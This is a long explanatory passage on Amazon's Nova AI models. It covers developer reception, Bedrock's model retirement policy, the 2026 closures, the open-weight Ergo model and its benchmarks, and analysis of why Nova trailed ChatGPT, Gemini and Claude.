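Developers who published their own tests were most positive about the cheapest models, possibly because these suit jobs like Simon Willison's project of describing photos with Nova Lite. The low price makes such a project practical, and a few mediocre descriptions do little harm.

Developers had more trouble when they needed exact control over the output, as in Classmethod's try-on test with Canvas and AWS's first attempts at video search with Micro. On OpenRouter in 2026, Nova 2 Lite could call software tools but did not support the setting that forces a model to reply in JSON, a structured format that programs can read. Developers could still ask for JSON in the prompt, but they had to check each reply and deal with any that were malformed.

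### What nova.amazon.com offered

Amazon also let people try the models for free on nova.amazon.com, which it described on its recruitment site as a way for "developers and tech enthusiasts" to explore its AI. Visitors could type prompts, look for creative ideas and see how the models behaved. They could also describe a browser task in ordinary language and have Act try it.

The site looked somewhat like ChatGPT and could help with everyday tasks such as writing a letter, but Amazon used it mainly to attract developers. Its guide invited visitors to "start building for free" and directed AWS customers to Bedrock, where they could use the same models in their own software.

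Amazon does not seem to have published how many people used nova.amazon.com, how often they returned or how many became paying customers. The 50,000 customers may include people who only tried the free site. Alexa+ probably brought Amazon's AI to far more consumers, since millions had access to it in July 2025, but they had no particular reason to know it used Nova.

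## What did Amazon retire in 2026, what did it keep, and what did it build instead?

In September 2026, Amazon retired the image model Canvas, the video model Reel and the first Sonic speech model from Bedrock, and almost certainly Premier too. It kept selling its cheaper text models, a newer version of Sonic and its embeddings model. In December it released Ergo, a large open-weight model for programming and agents.

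Press reports in July combined these closures with a different but overlapping internal decision to move resources away from most of the high-end Nova models. AWS had announced the closures in March. The internal decision also affected Omni, which never had a closing date.

### How Bedrock retires a model

A model on Bedrock is Active until its developer decides to withdraw it and AWS marks it as Legacy. AWS promises to keep each model for at least 12 months and to leave at least six months between the Legacy notice and end of life (EOL).

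An application that already uses a Legacy model keeps working, but with several restrictions:

- New customers cannot start using the model.
- Existing customers may lose access if they do not use it for 15 days. AWS had earlier warned only of "inactivity", without giving a number.
- Nobody can start a new fine-tuning job or reserve new capacity. Versions that customers fine-tuned earlier continue to run.
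- After three months, the developer can raise the price.

After the end-of-life date, requests fail unless the customer has a private agreement with the developer. AWS does not automatically switch customers to another model, so a customer who misses the notices will have a broken application.

Amazon apparently did not raise prices for its own retiring models. AWS listed a date after which prices could rise for most of the other companies' models it was retiring that spring, but it listed none for Nova.

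AWS has also made exceptions to its six months' notice. In Mumbai, Seoul and Singapore, it moved Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to Legacy status on 10 October 2026 and set the model's closure for 13 November, 34 days later.

### The closures of September 2026

AWS gave the Nova models almost exactly the minimum notice:

| Model | Legacy | End of life | Time open to new customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 13 March 2026 | 14 September 2026 | 10½ months |
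| Nova Sonic (first version) | 13 March 2026 | 14 September 2026 | 11 months |
| Nova Canvas | 30 March 2026 | 30 September 2026 | almost 16 months |
| Nova Reel 1.0 | 30 March 2026 | 30 September 2026 | almost 16 months |
| Nova Reel 1.1 | 30 March 2026 | 30 September 2026 | under 12 months |

In its later list, from between mid-October and mid-November, AWS confirmed that Canvas, both versions of Reel and the first Sonic had closed. Premier was on neither that list nor the list of models still waiting to close. The list of closed models is incomplete, since it leaves out Amazon's Titan Image Generator v2, which was due to close on 30 June. After 14 September, AWS's page about Premier still listed the model as Legacy, next to an end-of-life date that had passed.

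Amazon most likely retired Premier on schedule. In its October guide to Nova, Amazon called the first-generation Pro its most capable multimodal model, which would make little sense if Premier were still available.

Retiring a model after a year or two is normal on Bedrock and does not by itself mean the model failed. On 30 September, the day Canvas and Reel closed, AWS moved more than two dozen models from Meta, Mistral, Google and other developers to Legacy status. Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, closed in most regions on 14 October 2026, after about 17 months, compared with 16 and a half months for Premier.

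Users of Claude Sonnet 4 could move to a newer Sonnet on the same service. Only users of some Nova models had a similar option.

### A Canvas customer's last six months

A furniture retailer, for example, might photograph each sofa once and use Canvas, fine-tuned to match its catalogue's style, to place it in different living rooms. At 4 cents each, 20,000 images a year would cost $800.

The retailer's fine-tuned version kept running after 30 March, apparently at the same price. But the retailer could no longer train a new version, so if it changed the look of its catalogue that summer, it had to rely on prompts and reference pictures.

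The 15-day rule could have ended a customer's access long before the closing date. A retailer that made its catalogue pictures only in April and August, for example, might have found in August that it had lost access. It could probably have prevented this by sending an automatic request every week, but only if it had known about the rule.

If the retailer overlooked AWS's notice and first heard of the closure from the news on 28 July, it had 64 days left to choose another model, test it and rewrite its software. Its requests began to fail on 30 September. It kept the pictures it had already made but lost the fine-tuned model, because Nova was not open-weight.

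Amazon had no generally available image model to replace Canvas. Titan Image Generator v2 was due to close three months before Canvas, so a customer who had moved from Titan to Canvas in early 2026 would have had to move again. Omni could make images, but only for Nova Forge subscribers, who paid a reported $100,000 a year. That would have paid for 2.5 million Canvas images, enough for 125 years at the retailer's volume. Omni was also weakest at changing backgrounds, the task the retailer needed most.

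In practice, the retailer had to use another company's model, on Bedrock or elsewhere. AWS told customers to move to an Active model but did not name one in its retirement lists. The retailer would have had to rewrite its prompts, repeat its fine-tuning if the new model supported it, and check what protection the new supplier offered against copyright claims.

### What users of Premier, Sonic and Reel could do

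Most Premier customers had an easier time, because Nova 2 Lite was better and cheaper. In March 2026, the month Premier went into Legacy, AWS was encouraging them to move to Nova 2 Lite. For the shop in the earlier example, which answers a million emails a month, the bill would have fallen from $8,750 to $1,350 with Nova 2 Lite's thinking switched off.

Customers who used Premier as a teacher for distillation lost more. They could keep using a Micro model already distilled from Premier, since Micro stayed on sale, but they could no longer use Premier to generate new training examples when the task changed. They could still use Pro as the teacher for Lite and Micro, but it was weaker than Premier.

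In April 2026, AWS published a detailed example of distilling Premier into Micro for video search. Premier had already been in Legacy for weeks, so a developer who had never used it could not have repeated the example.

Users of the first Sonic could move to Nova 2 Sonic and later to Nova 2.5 Sonic. Amazon had no model of its own to replace Reel, because none of the Nova 2 models could make videos.

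### What Business Insider reported in July

On 28 July 2026, Business Insider cited people familiar with the matter in reporting that Amazon was winding down most of its flagship Nova models, including Premier, Omni, Canvas and Reel. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Amazon Winds Down Most Flagship AI Models in Strategy Overhaul*, which carried Reuters' account of the report, added that Amazon was moving resources to a frontier-model effort under the researcher Pieter Abbeel. The news came days after Amazon cut jobs in its AGI organisation.

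Business Insider described the four models as being in KTLO mode, short for "keep the lights on", Amazon's internal phrase for a product that it maintains but hardly develops. Unlike a Legacy model, whose shutdown date customers know, a KTLO model may run for years without one, and customers may notice only that it has stopped improving.

AWS had put Premier into Legacy four and a half months before the report, and Canvas and Reel four months before it, so their users learned little from the report about when they had to leave. The new information was that Amazon had also cut back Omni, which was less than eight months old, and was spending the resources on a different team.

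That change was probably well under way by March. *Amazon Unveils Ergo, Its First Open-Weights AI Model for Coding Agents* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Amazon assembled its Frontier Model Research (FMR) team about 11 months before Ergo's release, so FMR existed about two months before AWS sent the first Legacy notices.

Amazon did not deny the report. A spokesperson told Reuters that the company always adapts its range to customers' needs, and that it continued to invest in "the Nova models our customers rely on today" and in frontier research, but did not specify which models those were. Amazon released Nova 2.5 Sonic later in 2026, so it was still developing at least one of them. But it seems to have released no stronger Nova text model after December 2025, which fits Business Insider's account.

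Business Insider's sources also expected the new flagship model to appear at re:Invent, and it did. They thought it might carry the Nova name, but Amazon decided against it.

In the autumn, AWS listed Omni as neither Legacy nor closed, and Amazon left it out of its October guide. AWS promises to keep models on Bedrock for 12 months after they launch there and to give six months' notice before retiring them. Omni apparently never got beyond preview, so Amazon could probably withdraw it without the 12 months or the notice. It is unclear whether Forge subscribers could still use it in December.

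### Every Nova product in December 2026

The table combines AWS's retirement lists with Amazon's October guide. "On sale" means a product was in the guide and had no closing date.

| Product | Status | Nearest replacement from Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Micro | On sale | Not needed |
| Nova Lite | No closing date, but no longer in the guide | Nova 2 Lite |
| Nova Pro | On sale | Nova 2 Lite |
| Nova Premier | EOL date passed on 14 September | Nova 2 Lite; Ergo for programming |
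| Nova Canvas | Closed 30 September | None generally available |
| Nova Reel 1.0 and 1.1 | Closed 30 September | None |
| Nova Sonic | Closed 14 September | Nova 2.5 Sonic |
| Nova Multimodal Embeddings | On sale | Not needed |
| Nova 2 Lite | On sale | Not needed |
| Nova 2 Sonic | No closing date | Nova 2.5 Sonic |
| Nova 2.5 Sonic | On sale | Not needed |
| Nova 2 Pro | Apparently never left preview; not in the guide | Ergo for programming; Nova 2 Lite for images and video |
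| Nova 2 Omni | Apparently never left preview; development cut back | Nova 2 Lite for text; none for making images |
| Nova Forge | On sale, with training recipes for Ergo too | Not needed |
| Nova Act | On sale | Not needed |

In November, AWS left Micro and Pro off its main page about the Nova models, so it may retire them next. But if AWS keeps to its six months' notice, any Nova model that was still Active in mid-October will remain available until at least mid-April 2027.

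### Ergo

Amazon released Ergo at re:Invent on 1 December 2026. It is a reasoning model for software engineering and for agents that carry out long, multi-step jobs. Customers can call it through Bedrock for $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens, or download its parameters from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters but uses only 55 billion of them for each token, according to KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026). This design is called a mixture of experts. In an ordinary Transformer, every parameter takes part in the calculation for every token. In a mixture of experts, some layers contain many smaller networks, the experts, and a component called a router picks a few of them for each token. Running a language model takes roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition:

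- with all 1.1 trillion parameters: 2 × 1,100 billion = 2,200 billion operations per token
- with 55 billion active parameters: 2 × 55 billion = 110 billion operations per token

Ergo needs about a twentieth of the computation of an ordinary model its size, which helps explain its price. Nova 2 Pro, Amazon's previous model for software engineering, cost $1.25 for input and $10 for output.

Ergo can take in a million tokens and write up to 128,000 in one reply, almost twice Nova 2 Lite's output limit. Millward (2026) reported in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* that Ergo produced more than 400 tokens a second on Bedrock. A limited preview called Turbo reached 2,200. At those speeds, the longest reply would take about five minutes on the standard service and one minute on Turbo. Amazon had not yet set a price for Turbo.

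Turbo runs on Trainium3SR, a system that pairs Amazon's Trainium3 chip with a new chip based on SRAM, a very fast kind of memory. A model must read its active parameters from memory for every token it generates, so faster memory can speed up its replies. Ergo's training depended less on Amazon's hardware. Herrera reported that Amazon had used a mix of chips, including Trainium, for the later stages.

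### Ergo's scores on Amazon's own tests

FMR built its own benchmark, FMR-Bench, from tasks in Amazon's businesses, ranging from retail to chip design, and kept them out of Ergo's training data. FMR-Bench has three parts, and the score of 65.4 that Amazon put first comes from AI SWE, its software engineering part. The table adds some of the public benchmarks that Amazon also reported:

| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra |
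|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMR-Bench: AI SWE | 65.4 | 58.6 | 85.3 | 78.7 | 80.8 |
| FMR-Bench: Ultra Long Horizon | 20.5 | 13.1 | 60.1 | 72.6 | 44.9 |
| FMR-Bench: Code Quality | 32.1 | 28.1 | 49.6 | 51.6 | 45.2 |
| DeepSWE | 74.2 | 77.9 | 71.3 | 75.2 | 71.2 |
| FrontierSWE v2 | 31.5 | 29.3 | 62.3 | 69.9 | 65.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 46.2 | 63.3 | 65.2 | 65.2 | 58.3 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 21.3 | 35.7 | 61.2 | 70.2 | 67.9 |
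| AutomationBench-AA | 70.0 | 73.3 | 69.5 | 76.4 | 68.5 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is open-weight like Ergo. The other three rivals are closed.

In comparing Ergo with closed models, Amazon generously described it as "in the mix with the frontier". On AI SWE, Ergo failed about 35 of every 100 tasks on the first attempt, while Claude Opus 5.5 failed about 15. The gap was largest on the longest tasks, which Amazon says Ergo is built for. Claude Fable 5.2 completed more than three times as many of them as Ergo. But Ergo clearly beat the previous generation of closed models on AI SWE, where GPT-5.5 scored 55.3 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 40.8.

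Among open-weight models, Ergo ranked first on all three parts of Amazon's own test, FMR-Bench, but on only one of the nine public benchmarks Amazon reported. That was FrontierSWE v2, where it beat the next open-weight model, the Chinese GLM 5.3, by 1.3 points. Kimi had the best open-weight score on the other eight.

Amazon argues that its private tasks are the most objective measure because no model can have seen them in training. That is an advantage over public benchmarks, whose questions and answers often end up online. But FMR built both the model and the test, and its development choices may have suited the kind of work Amazon does. Outsiders cannot check this because they cannot run FMR-Bench. The private scores could still be the better guide for a company whose software resembles Amazon's.

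Amazon also claimed first place for Ergo among US open-weight models, but only on its seven coding tests. On GDPval-AA, a test of professional work, Ergo scored 86.2 and came sixth of eight open-weight models. Two American models, Inkling 2 Small from Thinking Machines Lab and Meta's Muse Spark Open, ranked above it. The top six were within three points of each other, so the ranking means little, but these results show no advantage for Ergo outside programming.

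Amazon's figures for cost are more favourable. On AI SWE, Ergo took 14.3 minutes and cost $1.41 per task on average, compared with 21.7 minutes and $1.58 for Kimi. A failed task also costs money, so a fairer measure is:

cost per solved task = average cost per task / share of tasks solved

This gives $2.16 for Ergo and $2.70 for Kimi, which makes Ergo 20% cheaper, compared with the 10% Amazon advertised. The calculation uses AI SWE, where Ergo solves more tasks than Kimi. Ergo's saving could easily disappear on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where Kimi solves far more.

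### How far behind the leaders is Ergo?

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, expressed the gap in days. Raschka, who writes about how language models work, used the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, which puts models from different years on one scale. For each open-weight model, Raschka looked for the first public closed model with at least the same score:

delay = release date of the open-weight model − first date on which a closed model had reached its score

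Ergo scored 323, a level Claude Fable 5 had reached in June 2026. Ergo was therefore 175 days behind when it came out and 177 days behind on 3 December, or about six months. At that point, Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models with 368. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese open-weight model, scored 337 and was 93 days behind, so Ergo trailed it by about three months.

Ergo's six-month delay was also fairly long compared with those of earlier open-weight models. At release, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, Kimi K3 95 days and DeepSeek-R1 130 days. Six months is still short for a company whose previous models had fallen so far behind. However, Raschka's method compares only public models, and the leading developers may have reached Ergo's score earlier with unreleased ones.

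Ergo scored 38 on Artificial Analysis' main index, according to KIberblick. If that was version 5.0, the version in use in late October, Ergo was 10 points ahead of OpenAI's cheap GPT-6 Luna. Nova 2 Lite had scored 21 on the index's previous version, which was probably easier, so Ergo is much stronger than any Nova model that customers could buy.

Ergo placed similarly in agent tests. On 4 December, it scored 1,108 points on the Agent Arena Index, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon’s Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026). It was the best American open-weight model on the index, but only four points ahead of Inkling 2 Small, which was stronger in general chat. Ergo ranked fourth among the open models and 32nd overall.

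Ergo's best independent results are for office work. It scored 70.0 on AutomationBench-AA, one of the tests in the table above, narrowly beating both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. That score comes from a public leaderboard that Amazon does not run. On Briefcase-AA, another independently run test, Ergo's rating of 1615 was above GPT-6 Astra's 1570 but well below Claude Opus 5.5's 1797. A company that wants an agent for routine office jobs has good reason to try Ergo, especially at its price.

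KIberblick pointed out that Amazon left DeepSeek out of its comparisons. DeepSeek received more text requests on OpenRouter in October than any other developer, so many customers choosing an open-weight model would have wanted that comparison.

### Why release the weights?

*AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that Amazon said customers had asked it for an open-weight model from a US provider. They may have asked because the strongest open-weight model, by Raschka's figures, was Chinese, and some companies are unwilling or not allowed to depend on Chinese models. As Herrera noted, AWS also sells Chinese models, and Ergo lets it offer customers a non-Chinese alternative.

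Jason Anderson of Moor Insights & Strategy told Herrera that Amazon had chosen to compete on cost and efficiency, and had taken "a step backwards to take more steps forwards". LeMagIT's *Amazon Ergo* (2026) compared Amazon to Microsoft, since neither company outdoes OpenAI or Anthropic but each wants its own models that are good enough for itself and its customers. Both descriptions fit Ergo's scores, since its clearest advantages are in speed and price. Amazon made much the same case for Nova in 2024, but customers can now take Ergo away with them.

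Open weights would have solved the furniture retailer's problem with Canvas. A company that has downloaded Ergo can keep running it, including its own fine-tuned version, even if AWS later removes the model from Bedrock. Ergo has Amazon's own licence, which KIberblick described as more generous than its name suggests, though not open source. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, invited people to build Ergo into commercial products.

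Running it is much harder than downloading it. Ergo needs only 55 billion parameters for a given token, but the next token may need different ones, so all 1.1 trillion have to be ready in memory. The version on Hugging Face stores most of them in a format that uses four bits, or half a byte, each:

1.1 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 550 gigabytes

An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a company would need at least seven of them just to hold the model, and more to process long inputs. Most of the model's parameters are stored two to a byte, which probably explains why its download page shows 598 billion parameters instead of 1.1 trillion. The site may count each byte as one parameter.

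Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quoted TechCrunch's view that it was unclear how easy Ergo would initially be to run elsewhere, because Amazon had optimised it for its own chips. Ergo does work with vLLM and SGLang, the most popular programs for running open-weight models. Most companies will probably still use it through Bedrock, where they can get the advertised speeds without buying hardware. For them, the open weights are mainly useful as a way to leave Bedrock if they ever need to.

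### What Ergo does not replace

Ergo takes over the work that Amazon had intended for Nova 2 Pro. But it reads and writes only text, so it lacks most of Nova's multimodal abilities, such as describing a photograph, answering a question about a video or reading a scanned invoice. Customers who need those abilities can still use Nova 2 Lite and the first-generation Pro.

Ergo also cannot understand screenshots, so it is unlikely to replace the special version of Nova 2 Lite that Act uses to find buttons and forms on web pages. A developer could give Ergo a page's underlying code instead, but many older business systems provide little more than an image of the screen.

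Nova 2.5 Sonic still handles spoken conversation, and Nova Multimodal Embeddings still handles search across pictures, sound and video. Amazon's Hugging Face page lists only English as Ergo's language, although the model may well handle others. The first Nova text models were trained on text in more than 200 languages.

Ergo is too expensive to replace the small Nova models for simple text tasks. The shop with a million emails a month would pay $2,900 for the prompts and replies alone, about twice its bill with Nova 2 Lite. It would probably also pay for reasoning tokens, since Ergo is a reasoning model. At 2,000 reasoning tokens per email, the bill would be $8,900 with Ergo and $6,350 with Nova 2 Lite. Micro's output costs less than a twentieth as much as Ergo's, and for a task like sorting messages into five folders, that difference matters far more than intelligence.

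In December 2026, none of Amazon's generally available models could generate images or videos. Amazon had sold image generation on Bedrock since its Titan models, and the advertisers to whom it had marketed Canvas and Reel now had to get generated images and videos from other companies.

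## Why did Nova not rival ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude?

The best-supported explanation is that Amazon's strongest models were worse than its rivals' at the work customers would pay most for. Amazon's product teams seem to have concluded this, and the executive in charge of the models said something similar publicly in June 2026. It is less clear why Amazon built weaker models despite having so much money and so many chips. It spread its effort over many products and later reorganised repeatedly, but it has published too little to show how much harm either did.

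### What Reuters wrote

In a 28 July 2026 story carried by Asharq Al-Awsat, Reuters wrote that Amazon, unlike OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had "struggled to generate a buzz around its Nova models" and had instead "doubled down" on providing AI infrastructure to businesses.

Reuters was describing how much attention Nova received, not its quality or sales. Other outlets were harsher that week. Wilkins (2026), in *Amazon Is Gutting Its AI Division After Sustained Failure*, called Nova "about the farthest thing from a household name", although the article mistakenly credited Business Insider's reporting to Bloomberg. The Next Web's *Amazon is winding down most of its Nova AI models* described AI models as "a race it never led".

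The comparison with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude is also slightly unequal. All three are applications that anyone can use, and developers can also buy the models behind them, whereas Amazon sold Nova mainly to developers. Nova was unknown to the public, and developers passed it over too, since its share of companies' spending was small. These two failures may have different causes.

Claude is the most useful comparison for the second failure because Anthropic and Amazon sold to many of the same companies, often through the same service.

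### Were the models simply worse?

Peter DeSantis, who took charge of Amazon's models in December 2025, told CNBC on 17 June 2026 that they "haven't been at the very frontier for the very largest, most demanding workloads" (Stan, 2026, *Amazon AI chief admits models lag OpenAI and Anthropic*). A short description of the article cut this to "haven't been at the frontier", which sounds like a judgement on every Nova model. Under his full statement, a cheap model such as Micro could still be good at simple work, and independent test results mostly agree with that statement.

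DeSantis had run the group for only six months, so he was largely criticising models built under someone else. But Amazon was still selling those models, so he had no commercial reason to disparage them.

His predecessor, Rohit Prasad, had taken a different view, telling the newsletter Sources shortly before the Nova 2 launch that "none of these benchmarks are real." He wanted "real-world utility" instead, and thought a fair test would require every developer to use the same training data and keep the test questions out of it. As the newsletter pointed out, this argument was convenient for Amazon, whose flagship Nova model was then 79th in Arena's ranking. But it had some merit, because none of the 13 companies in the Stanford transparency index disclosed how much their training data overlapped with the tests they reported.

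But Nova seems to have done poorly by Prasad's own standard. Shopifreaks' *Amazon struggles to replace rival AI with in-house Nova models* (2026), a summary in an e-commerce newsletter, described Amazon's attempt to replace rivals' technology internally. Employees reportedly called the in-house models "Amazon Basics", after the company's brand of cheap household goods, and relied on Anthropic for the coding assistant Kiro and the shopping chatbot Rufus. Claude also answered some Alexa+ users' questions, according to Goldman.

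The newsletter's account is second-hand, but if it is right, it is the strongest evidence available because it rules out most other explanations. Amazon's engineers would have known about Nova even without a famous app. Their employer wanted them to use it and could presumably supply it at cost. If they still chose Claude for difficult work, the most likely reason is that Claude was better at it.

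The main objection to explaining Nova's low popularity by its quality is that the gap with its rivals was sometimes small. On Artificial Analysis' index, Nova Pro was only about five points behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet in December 2024, and Nova 2 Pro was 11 points behind the leaders a year later. DeepLearning.AI's *Amazon Steps Forward* said the second generation had raised Amazon's "competitive profile". If popularity were proportional to quality, Nova should have become far more popular than it did.

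A model can be nearly as good as the leaders and still attract few customers. A company that wants a model for programming has little reason to pick the fourth best. A company with simple work wants the cheapest model that does the job, and Google's small models cost nearly as little as Amazon's. The larger Nova models were neither the best nor the cheapest. The Next Web wrote that Amazon's systems "proved expensive to run for the value they returned", which fits Premier well but Micro badly. Nova 2 Pro came closest to the leaders, but very few customers could buy it because it was only a preview.

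So the quality gap largely explains why developers chose other models, but not why Amazon had that gap.

### Too many models at once

One answer is that Amazon tried to build too much. PYMNTS's *Amazon Mounts AI Reorganization Following Layoffs* (2026) cites Business Insider's reading of the July changes, that Amazon wanted to concentrate people and computing power on its largest priorities instead of investing across text, image and video models. The Next Web similarly contrasted Prasad's broad range with DeSantis's "fewer frontier bets". Herrera wrote that Amazon's AI strategy had "lacked some focus over the years".

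The list of releases supports the view that Amazon's AI group was overstretched. Amazon announced 12 Nova models in the year from 3 December 2024 to 2 December 2025. Seven were general models that wrote text, and the other five handled images, video, speech or search. It also launched Forge and Act that year. Premier and the promised any-to-any model both came late, which fits this view, although AI developers with a single product miss deadlines too.

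Google and OpenAI sold at least as wide a range of models as Amazon during this period, including text, image, video and speech models, and both stayed at the frontier. Amazon's long product list therefore can't by itself explain why it fell behind. It could explain this only if Amazon had fewer good researchers or fewer chips for each model than Google and OpenAI had.

Training a Nova model used chips that Amazon could have rented to customers, so it also cost Amazon the revenue from renting them out. That lost revenue is high when demand exceeds supply, as The Next Web implied it did by calling Amazon's computing power "scarce". Amazon was hardly short of chips overall, and it forecast capital spending of $220 billion for 2026, much of it for AI data centres. But an internal team with the third- or fourth-best model would still find it hard to argue that it should have the chips instead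 of Anthropic.

Nobody outside Amazon can check whether this happened, because the company has never published how much computing power it used for any Nova model or how it divided its chips between Nova and its customers.

Amazon also had a reason for some of the breadth. Dropping Reel in 2024 would have freed some people and chips for Premier but left Amazon's advertising business without the video generator it had asked for.

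### Three years of reorganisation

Amazon changed the leadership and structure of its AI work several times after 2023:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | Jassy pools the company's work on language models under Prasad, in what becomes the AGI organisation |
| 2024 | Amazon hires most of the team of the startup Adept and founds the AGI Lab under David Luan, one of Adept's founders |
| 2024 | Pieter Abbeel joins with other founders of the robotics startup Covariant |
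| 17 December 2025 | Jassy announces that Prasad will leave, and gives DeSantis charge of AI models, chips and quantum computing |
| February 2026 | Luan leaves |
| July 2026 | Amazon cuts jobs in the AGI organisation and closes the AGI Lab |

Goldman reported that almost all the leaders of the original AGI organisation were former Alexa executives. They had built a voice assistant that millions of people used, but mostly with older technology. Goldman also cited earlier Fortune reporting that Prasad had pushed the team to "get some magic" out of its language model, and that employees blamed Alexa's problems partly on a lack of adequate data.

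Amazon announced Prasad's departure 15 days after the Nova 2 launch, where he had presented the new models. In a message Amazon published, Jassy explained the change by saying that several new technologies had reached an "inflection point" and belonged together. DeSantis, whose background was in infrastructure, had spent more than 27 years at Amazon and had led EC2, AWS's computing rental service, when it launched in 2006. Abbeel, who took over frontier model research, was a professor of AI and robotics at Berkeley.

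*Amazon Confirms AGI Layoffs Ahead Of Q2 Earnings Report* (Millward, 2026) reports that on 22 July 2026 Amazon confirmed it was "eliminating some roles" in the AGI organisation, without disclosing how many. A spokesperson said the company was "sharpening our focus on the initiatives that matter most for customers". The AGI Lab closed at about the same time. It was apparently the 80-person research site in San Francisco whose closure GeekWire reported.

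茄子 (2026), drawing on Reuters' and CNBC's coverage, reported in *亚马逊AGI团队被曝裁员* that the cuts mainly affected people who customised models or worked on post-training, the stages that follow pretraining. Half a year earlier, according to Shopifreaks, executives had told teams to concentrate on post-training. Both reports are second-hand, but if they are accurate, some employees lost their jobs doing work that Amazon had recently made a priority. Abbeel's team may have taken over that work. Amazon had also cut more than 30,000 jobs across the company since October 2025, so the reductions may partly reflect general cost-cutting.

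Several employees said the direction of the Nova product line was unclear inside the company, according to 李's *算力资源有限，亚马逊砍掉多款自研AI，All in“旗舰大模型”*, a Chinese financial outlet's account of Business Insider's report.

This instability probably does not explain Nova's weakness, because most of it came after both generations of the models had launched. Prasad ran the AGI organisation from the summer of 2023 until the end of 2025, and Amazon planned, trained and launched both generations in that period, including Premier, which was well behind its rivals when it came out. The later upheaval was probably a response to the disappointing results.

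Instability may still explain why Nova fell further behind in 2026. Amazon released no stronger Nova text model that year, while OpenAI and Anthropic released several, and the gap more than doubled by June. The AGI organisation had lost its leader in December and the head of its research lab in February, which left it badly placed to keep up. But by then Amazon had decided to put its resources elsewhere, so even a stable organisation might have produced little.

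A different version of the argument, that Amazon kept the wrong leaders for too long, is consistent with the dates but rests only on the results. Anyone could make the same criticism of the leaders of any project that fell short.

### Selling Claude and OpenAI's models beside Nova

Shortly before Nova launched, Amazon raised its total commitment to Anthropic to $8 billion. An agreement in April 2026 brought the total to $33 billion by June, according to Stan. 茄子 put that agreement at up to $2.5 billion, but this must be a slip for $25 billion, since the total rose by that amount. Amazon may not have paid all of it yet, because the agreement was for "up to" that sum.

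In return, Anthropic agreed to favour Amazon's Trainium chips for training Claude and signed a long-term contract for computing power. The Next Web valued Anthropic's commitment to AWS at more than $100 billion. Amazon also continued to sell Claude through Bedrock.

OpenAI later became a partner of Amazon. By December 2025, it had agreed to spend $38 billion on AWS computing. Goldman wrote that month that Amazon was in talks to invest $10 billion in OpenAI and that OpenAI would use Trainium chips. By July 2026, OpenAI's commitment to AWS had grown to $138 billion, and Bedrock, which had sold no OpenAI models when Nova launched, offered them.

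The two commitments total more than $238 billion, which even over ten years is about $24 billion a year. AWS's whole AI business was running at just over $15 billion a year in early 2026. Some of the money is Amazon's own, since Anthropic can spend Amazon's investment on Amazon's chips. Even so, Anthropic and OpenAI were worth far more to AWS as customers than Nova was as a product. In the earlier example, Nova would earn $5.25 billion a year only if all 50,000 customers had the larger bill, which is very unlikely.

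This could have held Nova back in two ways. Customers could easily switch from Nova to Claude, so Nova had no captive market. Amazon also had less need for Nova to succeed because it could earn money from Nova's rivals. It kept promoting them even as it launched its next model, Ergo. On 2 December 2026, a day after Ergo's release, Amazon announced in *AWS and Anthropic bring Claude on-premises via AI Factories* (2026) that customers could run Claude in their own data centres on equipment that AWS manages, with access to "Claude's most intelligent models".

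Competition from other models sold on AWS is a weak explanation, however. It hurts a product only if customers prefer the alternative, so the explanation still depends on Nova's quality. Google also sells Claude through its cloud, and Gemini still became one of Claude's main rivals. If Amazon had refused to sell Claude, many customers would probably have bought it from another cloud company, and AWS would have lost their business without gaining Nova users.

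A lack of motivation is a more plausible explanation. Amazon could release a mediocre model and still report good results, while a bad model could threaten Anthropic as a company. But Amazon also had a reason to push Nova, because it presumably shares the revenue from Claude with Anthropic and keeps all of the revenue from Nova. Outsiders can't tell which motive was stronger, though Jassy's hope in 2023 for the company's "most ambitious" language models suggests that Amazon cared about the outcome.

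### No product that people knew

In July 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's launch, Jassy called generative AI "one of the biggest technical transformations of our lifetimes" but attributed many of the chatbots then available to a "hype cycle". He said Amazon was focused on the "substance cycle" (Confino, 2023), meaning roughly that it would build what businesses needed while others attracted attention.

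Amazon had an obvious consumer product for a language model in Alexa, which was already in millions of homes. But it had still not released the new version of Alexa in December 2024, when Prasad, asked for news, said only "stay tuned". Fortune (2024) attributed the delays to problems including the organisation's structure and the assistant's slow responses.

ChatGPT had been available for more than two years by the time Alexa+ reached millions of people in 2025. Alexa+ did little for Nova's reputation because its users heard the name Alexa, and Claude supplied some of the answers. The website nova.amazon.com carried Nova's name, but Amazon used it mainly to attract developers.

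This alone may explain the lack of buzz that Reuters noted, because few people discuss a model they have never knowingly used. Wilkins' article had the subheading "Wait, Amazon has AI models?", and a better score on a science test would not have fixed that lack of awareness.

The lack of a widely used chatbot could also have affected developers. People who use a chatbot at home may suggest it at work, and the company that makes it can learn from millions of conversations where its model fails. Axios wrote that AWS was "often still missing" from conversations about the latest AI, and that many chief information officers regarded Microsoft as their default AI cloud because of its partnership with OpenAI and the early success of its Copilot assistant.

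Microsoft's example also suggests a limit to this explanation, because the model that made its cloud attractive belonged to a partner. AWS could get the same advantage by selling Claude, and later OpenAI's models, without making Nova famous.

Claude's success is stronger evidence against the idea that Nova failed with developers because it lacked a popular app. Anthropic earned its 40% share of companies' spending in Menlo Ventures' survey largely through demanding work such as programming, where customers can test a model before they pay for it. Amazon sold both Claude and Nova on Bedrock, where they worked through the same interface and Nova was much cheaper. A company unfamiliar with either could have run both on its own code for a few dollars. Claude's reputation may have led some customers to try it first, but it is unlikely to have kept them paying several times as much.

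### Amazon's case that Nova did its job

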